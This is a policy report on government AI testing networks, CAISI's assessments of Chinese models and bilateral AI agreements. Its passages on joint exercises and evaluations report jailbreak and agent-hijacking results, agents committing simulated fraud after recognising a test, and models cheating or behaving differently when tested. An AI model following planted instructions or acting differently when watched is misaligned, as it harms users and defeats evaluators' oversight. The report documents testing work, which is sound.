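Safeguards in the other languages were usually a little weaker than in English, but stayed within about 10–15% of the English results. They were weakest against jailbreaks. In several languages, including Kiswahili and Malay, the models sometimes warned the user and then gave some of the harmful instructions anyway. An official in Nairobi could use that finding, and no American report of the time offered a comparable one. But Vij and colleagues did not disclose which of the two models received which scores, so even here members published less about particular models than they knew.

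The same nine members took part in the last exercise, which tested agents, or models that use software tools to carry out tasks. The Network published the findings in July 2025. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reported on two strands of work.

Singapore led the testing strand on fraud and leaks of private information. The testers gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools so that no real money or data was at risk. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as obtaining a fake passport. In others, the user asked for something harmless, but a file or website contained a hidden malicious instruction. The larger model passed about 46% of the time on average and the smaller one 23%. These pass rates overstate the danger, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or not managing to use its tools. Some agents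 recognized the situation as artificial and committed the fraud with a warning against doing it in real life.

Britain led the strand on hacking. Its institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models on 119 challenges, changing one setting at a time. They found that five attempts per challenge were about as informative as ten, and that these models gained almost nothing from a limit above a million tokens. One model used up its 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failures on the harder challenges, but hardly improved when the testers doubled the limit. Such findings save money, but they can go out of date quickly. Nine months later, Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens.

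The Americans contributed indirectly to the hacking strand. The testers used CAISI's version of Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges. CAISI had put its version online for anyone to download.

None of these exercises appears to have given members access to an unreleased model. The named models were all open-weight, and so were most of the unnamed ones. The main exception was the larger model in the fraud tests, which was closed. Its developer had already described its language abilities, so it had presumably been released. Singapore ran those tests and sent the transcripts to the other members for grading.

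The Network therefore taught common methods but did not supply early information about frontier models. Officials may have exchanged test results privately at its meetings, as the mission statement allowed, but no public document records this. The methods were still valuable because they help governments test open-weight models properly and judge each other's reports more critically.

### The American absence in early 2025

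The Network had planned to present further work at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, three weeks after President Trump took office. According to anonymous sources cited in Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025), the new administration cancelled trips by Commerce and Homeland Security officials, including staff of the US AI Safety Institute. Vice President Vance went instead, with officials from the White House science office. Hallam's *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reports that Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could stifle the industry, and that the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration.

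Britain did not sign either, but it helped lead the language exercise published that week. A government could evidently reject the summit's politics and continue the technical work. The United States, which held the chair, rejected the politics and also stopped the technical work.

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources listed the United States among the participants when the Network's directors met in Vancouver in July, about six weeks after Lutnick had created CAISI. American involvement was therefore weakest in the last months of the US AI Safety Institute and recovered somewhat under CAISI. The change of administration explains the earlier absence better than CAISI's mandate does, because the mandate did not yet exist when the trips to Paris fell through.

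In Vancouver the Network also published a research agenda on AI-generated content, led by Australia and Canada. The United States had helped fund work on this subject in 2024, and the other members were able to continue without the Americans after Lutnick left it out of CAISI's tasks.

### The new name

CAISI hosted the next meeting, in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS. The members confirmed there that the Network's new name would be the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. A UK government press release of 9 December, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributed the name change to the Network's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development.

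*Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) had reported the plan a day earlier from a draft document, which also described a "re-focus". Neither account names a government that asked for the new name. The US is an obvious candidate, but the UK had removed "safety" from its own institute's name before the US did. Singapore and Canada kept the word in theirs.

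The 2024 mission statement and the 2025 press release differ as follows.

| Subject | Mission statement, November 2024 | Press release, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Advance AI safety, help governments understand risks, minimise harm | Build shared ways to measure and evaluate advanced AI, increase public trust and adoption |
| Risks | "Potential global risks" alongside benefits | No mention |
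| Results of members' own tests | May share them "as appropriate" | No mention |
| Joint testing | May conduct exercises | No mention |
| Common methods | Best practices for testing, shared ways to interpret tests | Best practices for evaluation and measurement |
| Poorer countries | Engage countries at all levels of development | No specific commitment |
| Members | Ten | The same ten |

A press release is looser than a mission statement, so an omission from it doesn't prove that the members abandoned something. They may still have been free to share test results. But the change of emphasis is consistent, from understanding AI in order to prevent harm in 2024 to measuring it well in 2025 so that people would trust and use it. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, made trust the theme of his statement and did not mention danger.

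Common testing methods survived the renaming best, and they were also the part the Network had delivered. The clearest loss was the reference to members' own test results. It had been optional from the start, and there is no public sign that anyone had used it, but an ally could have cited it when asking Washington for a result.

### Guidance and open questions in 2026

In February 2026 the Network published what its members had agreed on in San Diego, and some of what they had not. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says that evaluators should state in advance what they want to find out, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and report how uncertain the results are. They should also make their main findings understandable to non-specialists and consider how models behave in different languages.

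These rules are sensible for anyone who has to rely on another government's report, but they are less useful when there is no report. CAISI had agreed on how to present test results, yet it was not publishing separate evaluations of American models that its partners could check against that standard.

Members did not agree on what evaluators should share or keep secret. They also left open whether evaluations should start from a "risk model", a theory of how the ability being tested could lead to real-world harm. In 2024 the same ten members had announced a common basis for assessing risks. They were now more hesitant about tying tests to particular dangers, though this was not a direct reversal, since a risk model is a narrower tool.

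CAISI gave its own account of the agreement on 13 February, in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). It claimed credit for founding the Network and said the consensus reflected many of its own efforts. It said it took part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions, including at the coming AI summit in India.

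Members planned to use their meeting in India to compare lessons and set priorities. At the summit, the United States signed the general declaration, after refusing to sign the one in Paris. Michael Kratsios of the White House science office still repeated that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI (Brookings, *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*). A forum that agrees on testing methods but doesn't bind its members fits this policy well.

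The Network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), at the time of its next meeting, in Seoul. The document explains how to run tests in which software, often another language model, grades the answers. Its intended readers are independent evaluators who use existing tests, including those who work for businesses.

The pilot had shown that small choices by the tester can change the score, and much of the advice addresses this problem. Evaluators try different instructions and settings to get the best out of a model. If they do this with the questions used for the final score, they may end up with settings that suit those questions and little else. The Network therefore recommends splitting the questions into three separate sets. Evaluators explore with two to five questions, adjust their settings on 70–80% of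 the total, and keep the remaining 20–30% unseen until the final test. These shares are a rule of thumb, since a very large test needs a smaller proportion for adjustment.

The Network also advises evaluators to record whether safeguards were on, keep complete logs, and watch for models that look up answers online or behave differently because they recognise a test.

The document leaves out most of the tests a security service would want, including attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, tests of models' behavioral tendencies, and studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task. It also excludes the interpretation of results, which was one of the Network's stated aims in 2024. The Network explained that new evaluators would probably start with automated tests and that it might cover other kinds later.

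The guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, CAISI's draft on automated testing, and refers readers to it throughout. It also cites a CAISI paper on how models cheat in tests and a joint paper by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute on analysing logs. But the guidance is narrower than CAISI's draft, which NIST said covers AI agents as well as language models, so CAISI's influence alone doesn't explain the narrow scope.

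CAISI's part in the Seoul meeting is less clear. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the United States as a member but does not list who attended. The Canadian, French, Singaporean and EU institutes wrote essays on the questions left open in February, but CAISI and UK AISI did not.

### A useful forum or a narrower one

The case for the new name is that it let American officials take part in a forum their government might otherwise have left. Under the old name, they missed two joint exercises and the Paris summit. They then hosted the San Diego meeting, endorsed the consensus and supplied much of the material for the guidance. This benefits the smaller members because, if they use methods similar to CAISI's, they can repeat its published tests on open-weight models and check the results.

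The Vancouver meeting weakens this argument, because American officials attended it five months before the renaming, when the Network still had "safety" in its name. They therefore didn't need the new name in order to come back, though it may have made it easier for them to host a meeting or defend the Network at home.

The argument against the new name is that members now have less freedom to discuss danger. The press release and the guidance both support this. So does the apparent end of the joint exercises, since neither of the Network's main announcements in 2026 mentions a fourth. The 2025 exercises covered safeguards, fraud and hacking, but the 2026 guidance does not cover attacks on safeguards or tests of agents. Members said in Seoul that agents would get particular attention next.

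The members still discuss dangerous subjects. Canada's contribution to the essays, *What information should AI evaluators share?* by its industry department, ISED, covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and jailbreaks. It recommends that evaluators publish as much as they safely can and share the rest selectively, depending on the audience. Model developers could get full details of a vulnerability, while governments and other trusted bodies could get sensitive results under suitable controls. The essay names the Network's members as possible recipients of findings about jailbreaks.

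Canada's proposal is closer to what allies need than anything in the Network's agreed documents, but it is only a proposal. Canada was still making it in 2026, which suggests that members had no regular arrangement of this kind. Applying it to American models would require the consent of the companies and probably of Washington, whose representatives come to the Network to advocate for American interests.

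The renaming therefore narrowed the Network's stated aims more than it reduced the information allies received. The 2024 pilot, run under American leadership while "safety" was still in the name, already focused on methods and used a model that anyone could download. Allies lost the prospect of shared test results, which members had said they might one day exchange, but the Network still helps them run their own tests.

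Important results still came through groups smaller than the full network. UK AISI published its report on the Seoul meeting on 23 July 2026, the same day that it and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3, which included results from American models. The other eight members could read about the assessment online.

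## CAISI's published assessments of Chinese models

CAISI has published five model assessments since September 2025, all of Chinese models, and any government can read them.

| Published | Model and developer | Model's release | Main finding | Political censorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (DeepSeek) | From January 2025 | Behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption | Tested |
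| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | 6 November 2025 | Best Chinese model at its release, but behind the leading American ones | Tested |
| 1 May 2026 | V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | April 2026 | About eight months behind | No results |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 16 June 2026 | Probably the best open-weight model at its release | No results |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI), jointly with the UK institute | 16 July 2026 | Well behind the best models at hacking, but ahead of GLM-5.2 | No results |

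Allies waited one to five weeks after a model's release for CAISI's assessment, except for the first report, which covered some models that had been out for months.

CAISI published no results on censorship after December 2025, which fits Representative Khanna's complaint that it had stopped publishing certain findings on propaganda. Its last results showed that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. These were useful because a ministry in Madrid, for example, could not have guessed the Spanish result from tests in Chinese and English alone.

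### The DeepSeek evaluation of 2025

CAISI compared the three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and with Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, including some private ones it built with universities and other agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results.

- Capability. The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek one, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.
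- Cost. One American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance.
- Hijacking. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.
- Jailbreaks. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
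- Censorship. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives. The test used 190 questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

NIST's summary warns of risks to developers, consumers and American national security, but doesn't list practical advice. According to Daily Security Review, the full report urges developers to prefer models that resist manipulation, to add their own protections and to weigh the total cost of using a model.

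Lutnick went further in the announcement, saying the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", but CAISI had tested the products of only one foreign company. An official in Paris could reasonably conclude from the hijacking results that no ministry should let a DeepSeek agent read its email, but the report contains nothing about the French developer Mistral or any other company in an allied country.

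The evidence for the cost claim is also narrow. NIST's heading is that DeepSeek models cost more than comparable American ones, but the figure comes from comparing V3.1 with a single model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified as GPT-5-mini. When CAISI repeated the comparison with V4 Pro in 2026, the Chinese model was cheaper than its American counterpart on five of seven benchmarks, and CAISI listed this among its key findings.

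The December report on Kimi K2 Thinking has a similar mismatch between its summary and its table. CAISI called the model only a modest improvement on V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. The table shows no improvement on one cyber benchmark, but a rise from 36.7% to 50.5% on the other. On one of the two mathematics benchmarks, Kimi K2 Thinking had the highest score in the table, above GPT-5. Allied governments that read only the summary could underestimate the improvement.

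### The GLM-5.2 assessment of 2026

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is much drier, with no comment from Lutnick, no tests of cost or censorship, and no recommendations. The main comparison models were Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, an American model six months older. Its gap with the newest American models varied widely by subject. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, slightly above Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, where a model has to turn 41 known vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, GLM-5.2 completed 21.4% of the possible steps, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

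In its security tests, CAISI first tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, planting them in simulated emails, calendar entries and documents, and none worked. It then used an automated system that keeps generating new attacks against a particular model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models but not for as long as the closed American ones.

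The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI added a jailbreak. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building an attack without an openly criminal purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models.

CAISI warned that these results are a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals. The same is true of DeepSeek's models, but NIST's 2025 summary did not mention it. The 94% figure therefore matters much more to a company that wants to run a DeepSeek chatbot for its customers than to a security service, which has to assume that capable criminals will remove the safeguards.

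### Eight months or four to seven

CAISI's best-known kind of result is a single figure for how far Chinese models are behind. To calculate it, CAISI borrows a method from educational testing, item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

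CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all its results, then converts θ to a scale on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro got 800 points, Opus 4.6 got 999 and GPT-5.5 got 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would have about a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 about a 93% chance. V4 Pro's nearest American equivalent was GPT-5, which was about eight months older.

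In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published its own comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It puts them four to seven months behind closed models, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. The testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 separate cyber tasks and ten attempts at simulated attacks such as "The Last Ones", an attack on a company network that Mythos Preview was the first to complete.

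The table shows which older model each institute considered equivalent, and how much older it was.

| Model | CAISI, all subjects | CAISI, cyber | UK, separate cyber tasks | UK, "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 (8 months) | No equivalent given | Opus 4.5 (5 months) | Below Sonnet 4.5 (7 months) |
| GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 (6 months) | Opus 4.6 (4 months) | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (4 months) | Opus 4.5 (just under 7 months) |

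Most of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing different things. CAISI's eight-month figure is for V4 Pro across five subjects, while the British range is for two models in cyber alone. Both institutes estimated GLM-5.2's cyber ability. CAISI judged it equivalent to Opus 4.6. The British institute did the same on its separate tasks, but on "The Last Ones" it chose the slightly older Opus 4.5, so CAISI was, if anything, more generous to the Chinese model. Because the institutes used largely different tests, their similar results are good evidence that CAISI's mandate to promote American AI did not distort the measurement.

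The British figures give CAISI's longer estimate some support. On the simulation "The Last Ones", V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a frontier model in cyber even when it was released. By that measure, V4 Pro was more than seven months behind the frontier, outside AISI's headline range. AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence than the 70 tasks because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model that stops halfway lacks hacking skill or only the ability to carry out a long plan.

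In its charts, CAISI divided models into American and Chinese and treated the gap between them as a lead in a race. The British institute divided models into open and closed, and treated the gap as the time defenders have to prepare before criminals can get today's best capabilities without safeguards. A hospital administrator in any allied country needs to know how long that is. An ally can also work it out from CAISI's numbers, because the leading open-weight models in both studies are Chinese.

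### The critics

Brand and Lambert, who write about open models in the newsletter *Interconnects*, objected to CAISI's V4 Pro evaluation two weeks after it came out. In *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (2026), they argue that three of the nine benchmarks account for the large gap, and that each has a problem. CAISI ran only part of its hacking benchmark on V4 Pro and estimated the rest, its programming benchmark PortBench is private, and it scored the abstract reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. They point to an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks in a similar way and gives a gap of roughly three to seven months.

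CAISI's own table supports their arithmetic. Opus 4.6 beat V4 Pro by 14 to 17 percentage points on each of the three disputed benchmarks. V4 Pro led on four of the other six and trailed by at most five points on the remaining two. The three disputed results could still be accurate. The other six benchmarks are public and so easier to prepare for, and both models scored at least 90% on four of them, which leaves little room for a difference to show. A private test that a developer could not have trained on is more trustworthy in this respect, though outsiders can't check it.

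CAISI had anticipated part of the criticism, stating in its evaluation that it had committed to its benchmarks in advance and had not picked them for their results. It also contrasted them with the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, on which V4 Pro seemed only about two months behind. This answers the charge of cherry-picking but not the complaint that the tests were unrepresentative.

Brand and Lambert's other objection is that CAISI runs every model in the same simple set-up, without the specialised coding tools that developers train their models to use. CAISI has published no direct reply, but its GLM-5.2 assessment partly addressed the objection. CAISI used Z.ai's recommended instructions for the mathematics tests, which raised scores by 5–10%, and adapted its set-up for ExploitBench to match the public version, but kept its standard agent for most of the other tasks. Brand thinks open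 models are close to closed ones in real use, while Lambert thinks the closed ones are further ahead.

Eric Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* is harsher and calls the 2025 report "a political hit piece". Hartford makes models without safeguards and so has an interest in the matter. The essay is wrong to say that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models, since the comparison included gpt-oss, but two of its complaints are stronger. CAISI looked for Chinese political bias but not for American bias, which an allied government might also want to know about. The report's warnings also blurred the difference between sending data to DeepSeek's servers in China and running a downloaded copy on one's own computers, which need not send the data anywhere. CAISI was clearer about this in its GLM-5.2 assessment, which said that it had run a downloaded copy on its own cloud servers and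 that tests of Z.ai's online service might give different results.

### What allies could have found out themselves

CAISI got GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models. Irregular, a private company, also tested its own copy and described the work in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. CAISI's reports are therefore most detailed on the models that allies can most easily test themselves.

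In practice, few allies can do this well. Computing costs relatively little. AISI estimated that one full attempt at "The Last Ones" would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 at Z.ai's advertised prices, or about $460 for ten. The main obstacle is the cost of staff who can build a realistic network, notice when a model has failed because of a faulty set-up, and judge what the score means for a real hospital. Britain has such people, but a small country might have only a handful. For that country, a free CAISI report with an appendix on methods is much better than nothing, and its staff can still check some of the results with ExploitBench, which is public.

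The Kimi K3 assessment was useful even to Britain, because CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, published it before Moonshot AI had released the model's weights, when no government could yet run its own copy. They reported that Kimi K3 had completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts and that its safeguards had not stopped it from trying. Allies learned, a few days before anyone could download the model, that it could attack a small and poorly defended company network once it was inside. The evidence was thin, however. The overall cyber score came from ExploitBench alone, and the report gives GLM-5.2 24% on that benchmark, although CAISI had published 21.4% six days earlier.

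Readers can also easily allow for CAISI's American bias, because it is explicit in the agency's mandate. They can accept the measurements and reject the policy. Axios reported that Representative Darin LaHood hoped the DeepSeek report would win support for banning the company's models from US government devices. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argued that Britain should not follow if Washington tightened its restrictions on Chinese AI, since a ban on open-weight models would hurt British firms that can't afford the big American developers' prices. British ministers can weigh that advice against their own institute's tests, but most other governments would have to rely on American tests to decide whether to copy an American ban.

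For allies, the most valuable numbers in these reports may be the scores of the American models used for comparison. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested the capabilities of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards off, which no ally could do without the developers' help. Britain's AISI publishes reports on American models in their own right, including Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. CAISI gives allies only the results needed to show how far behind a Chinese model is. The GLM-5.2 appendix has nine scores for Mythos Preview, in hacking, programming, science and mathematics. An allied government could not tell from these scores whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

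## Bilateral agreements: the US technology deals of 2025 and the UK–Canada partnership of 2026

An ally that wants more information than CAISI publishes can try to negotiate for it. Britain signed a memorandum on AI safety with the United States in April 2024. In the autumn of 2025, Britain, Japan and South Korea each signed a much broader technology deal with the Trump administration. The administration suspended the British deal within three months, during a trade dispute. In October 2026, Britain and Canada announced a partnership on AI security that did not involve the United States.

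### The memorandum of 2024

Gina Raimondo and Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, signed the memorandum on 1 April 2024, five months after their governments announced the two institutes. According to the UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a common approach to evaluating models, do technical research together, explore staff exchanges, and run at least one joint test on "a publicly accessible model". They also intended to share information "across the breadth of their activities", within the limits of national law and contracts.

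This promise of information is about as broad as an ally could ask for, but the exception for contracts may exclude much of that information. OpenAI or Anthropic could presumably have insisted on confidentiality in their contracts, which would have prevented the Americans from telling the British what they had found.

The institutes did more than they had promised. The Llama 3.1 pilot met the commitment to test one public model, but they also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release, which the summary did not require. The wording of such agreements, including the later ones, is therefore a poor guide to how closely the testers will work together.

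### What the three deals of 2025 cover

Britain and the United States signed their Technology Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025. Under the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute would advance their partnership "towards a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". They would work towards best practices in standards and measurement, improve their understanding of "the most advanced model capabilities", and exchange staff.

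The Japanese deal followed on 28 October. The *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (Cabinet Office of Japan, 2025) refers to "advancing and refocusing" the partnership between CAISI and Japan's AI Safety Institute. It also covers metrology, standards and a better understanding of advanced models, and gives the purpose of this understanding as "to drive continued AI adoption". It doesn't mention staff exchanges between the institutes.

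South Korea signed a day later. *US signs collaboration agreements with Japan and South Korea* quotes the White House describing that deal as "refocusing the partnership" between CAISI and the Korean institute on metrology and standards. MeriTalk, a trade publication, summarized the institutes' task as aligning global standards.

Neither the British nor the Japanese text mentions access to unreleased models or the exchange of test results. CAISI could hardly have promised access, because the models belong to the companies, but it could have promised to share results where contracts allowed, as its predecessor had done in 2024. An official who wanted to pass on a test result could still cite the line about understanding advanced models, more easily under the British text than under the Japanese one, which emphasizes adoption.

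The White House's summary of the British deal, *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025), also uses the word "refocuses", but the text that Britain signed uses only "advancing". Nobody has publicly explained the difference. It may reflect that Britain had already dropped "safety" from its institute's name and so had less to refocus.

Cooperation between the institutes is a small part of all three deals. It comes last of eight items on AI in the British text and seventh of eight in the Japanese one. The British document also covers nuclear power, fusion, quantum computing and 6G, and commits the two governments to promoting exports of "chips, data centers, and models". The Japanese one adds drug supply chains, space and stricter protection of sensitive technologies. The Korean deal also covers quantum technology, biotechnology and space. According to Asia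 Business Daily (2025), it eased Korean worries about the US designation of South Korea as a sensitive country.

None of the deals is legally binding. The British and Japanese texts both say so, and neither commits any money. McKenzie (2025), in *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea*, reported the same of the Korean deal. A government can withdraw from the British or Japanese deal by giving written notice.

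The British and Japanese texts differ most in when they take effect. Japan's took effect as soon as both sides had signed. Britain's "becomes operative alongside substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, the trade agreement that Britain and the US had outlined in May 2025. On paper, staff exchanges between British and American testers therefore depended on progress in trade talks on subjects such as beef and steel.

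### The pause

They did not make enough progress to satisfy the US government. Reuters' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* (16 December 2025) cited officials who said the United States was stalling the deal over Britain's digital regulation and food standards.

The longest-running dispute was over the digital services tax, a 2% charge on what search engines, social media and online marketplaces earn from British users. It raises roughly £800 million a year from American technology companies, according to City AM's *US puts UK tech deal on ice after Budget digital tax move*. In May, the US Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet* on the trade agreement had already called the tax "discriminatory" and "unjustified". The British chancellor nevertheless confirmed shortly before the pause that the tax would stay. A British official told City AM that the Americans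 were engaged in "hardball negotiating". Neither side appears to have had a complaint about AI testing.

For months, British ministers avoided confirming the pause directly. When a member of Parliament asked what it meant for cooperation on AI, Lloyd (2026), in *Trade Agreements*, replied with news about quantum research and a fusion company. When another asked whether the deal had been suspended, Narayan (2026), in *Trade Agreements*, effectively confirmed that it had by looking forward to "resuming work on this partnership".

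In May, Chris Bryant, the trade minister, put it more plainly in his *Letter from the Minister of State for Trade* (2026) to the Business and Trade Committee. He wrote that the United States had "paused the TPD at the end of last year" and that work on civil nuclear power had reopened in January. He said a ministerial working group meant to steer the whole deal would meet once cooperation had fully resumed. The Department for Business and Trade's written evidence to the committee that month described "strong and sustained progress" on American technology investment and did not mention the pause.

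The deal has partly revived since then. In June, Britain's technology department (DSIT) said in *Trade Agreements* (2026) that ministers were still discussing the deal's joint projects with the Americans, but it did not answer a question about progress in setting up the working group. In August, the Trump administration threatened 100% tariffs on countries with digital taxes, and Britain said it was willing to discuss its own, according to *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (Ventura, 2026). *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reported that by 27 October the revival was still only partial and talks on the tax and on online safety rules had stalled. Civil nuclear power is the only part of the deal that the British government has publicly confirmed as reopened.

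### Did the institutes stop working together?

Some of the evidence suggests that they did. The clause on the two institutes belongs to the AI part of the deal, which Bryant did not list as reopened. The business group BritishAmerican Business reported in its *UK US Economic Prosperity Deal One Year Progress Review* that most of the deal's workstreams had been paused for several months. There is no public record of the planned staff exchange. When a member of the House of Lords asked in June for an assurance that the British institute could work closely with its American counterparts, the minister praised the institute and said, "We are in touch with the US Government" (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Her answer fell short of that assurance, though the debate was about new American restrictions on two AI models, and she had reason to choose her words carefully.

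The evidence that contact continued is better. In early 2026, soon after the pause began, CAISI announced a paper it had written with the UK institute, the security company Gray Swan and several AI developers. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes their analysis of a public contest in which more than 400 people tried to hijack AI agents. The partners may have finished most of the work before December, so the paper is weaker evidence of continued contact than it seems.

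The joint assessment of Kimi K3 is much stronger evidence that the institutes kept working together. They published it a week after the model's release in July 2026, so they must have done the work while most of the deal was on hold. They could hardly have tested a new model and agreed on a text that quickly if they had stopped talking in December. The assessment also includes results for American models with their safeguards off, which an ally would expect to lose access to first if the US government wanted to show displeasure.

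The pause also did not affect the British institute's access to the companies' models, which it gets under its own arrangements with the developers and not through the deal. In April, Narayan (2026) said in *Artificial Intelligence* that the institute had tested more than 30 models from leading developers. In the Lords debate, the minister said that the institute had tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their release.

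The pause therefore stopped the deal's formal processes and probably the staff exchange, but not the technical work. One likely reason is that the institutes didn't need the deal to cooperate. Its text leaves existing agreements unaffected, and neither government appears to have cancelled the 2024 memorandum. CAISI also benefits from the partnership. The British created the simulated company network on which both institutes tested Kimi K3, and much of the experience of running models through it was also theirs.

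### Safety information as a bargaining matter

The American government included cooperation between AI testers in a package that it could suspend over a tax, and then suspended it. In that sense, safety information became part of a trade negotiation. But no public evidence shows that American officials singled out the institutes or threatened to withhold a test result, or that Britain offered anything to protect the institutes. The nuclear projects and promised investment were much more valuable, and were probably what both sides had in mind.

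A threat aimed at the institutes would also have put little pressure on Britain, because the British had their own testers and their own arrangements with the companies. Such a threat could work better against an ally that relied on American briefings, but that ally may have received little through its deal.

Japan is a useful comparison because its deal, unlike Britain's, had no trade condition. In March 2026, while most of the British deal was on hold, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the alliance with Japan reported cooperation on drug supply chains under the Japanese deal. If the deals were an important source of information about frontier models, Japan should have started to catch up with Britain during these months. Yet Britain could test Claude Mythos Preview that spring and Japan could not. Private briefings to Tokyo might narrow this gap, but the visible difference comes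 from Britain's testing institute and its relations with the companies.

Britain and the US could also keep other security cooperation on AI separate from their trade dispute over taxes when they wanted to. In September 2026, the British defence ministry and the Pentagon announced a partnership on AI and autonomous systems, partly to protect critical infrastructure (Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026)). The partnership is for building military systems that work together. It doesn't cover testing commercial models, so it doesn't replace the clause on the institutes.

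The lack of a working group may be a lasting effect of the pause. The group would have given ministers a regular meeting at which Britain could complain if American policy hindered its testers. Such a meeting would have been useful in September 2026, when American officials asked for new models to be kept from the British institute.

### Britain and Canada make their own arrangement

Britain and Canada announced their partnership on 13 October 2026, a day after Reuters published *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). The partnership renews one from May 2024, and British ministers had spoken of such plans well before September, so the timing alone doesn't show that Britain was looking for partners it could rely on. In April, after the British tests of Mythos Preview, Liz Kendall said that Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as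 France, Germany and Canada. She said many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)).

The partners are the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which, like the US center, is abbreviated CAISI. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out three areas of work.

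1. The two governments will develop compatible standards for AI security and choose priorities for common international ones.

2. They will share more information, using "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes are Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, which have shared intelligence for decades.

3. They will set up regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, emerging risks and methods of evaluation. They are also "exploring" exchanges of staff and coordinated evaluations.

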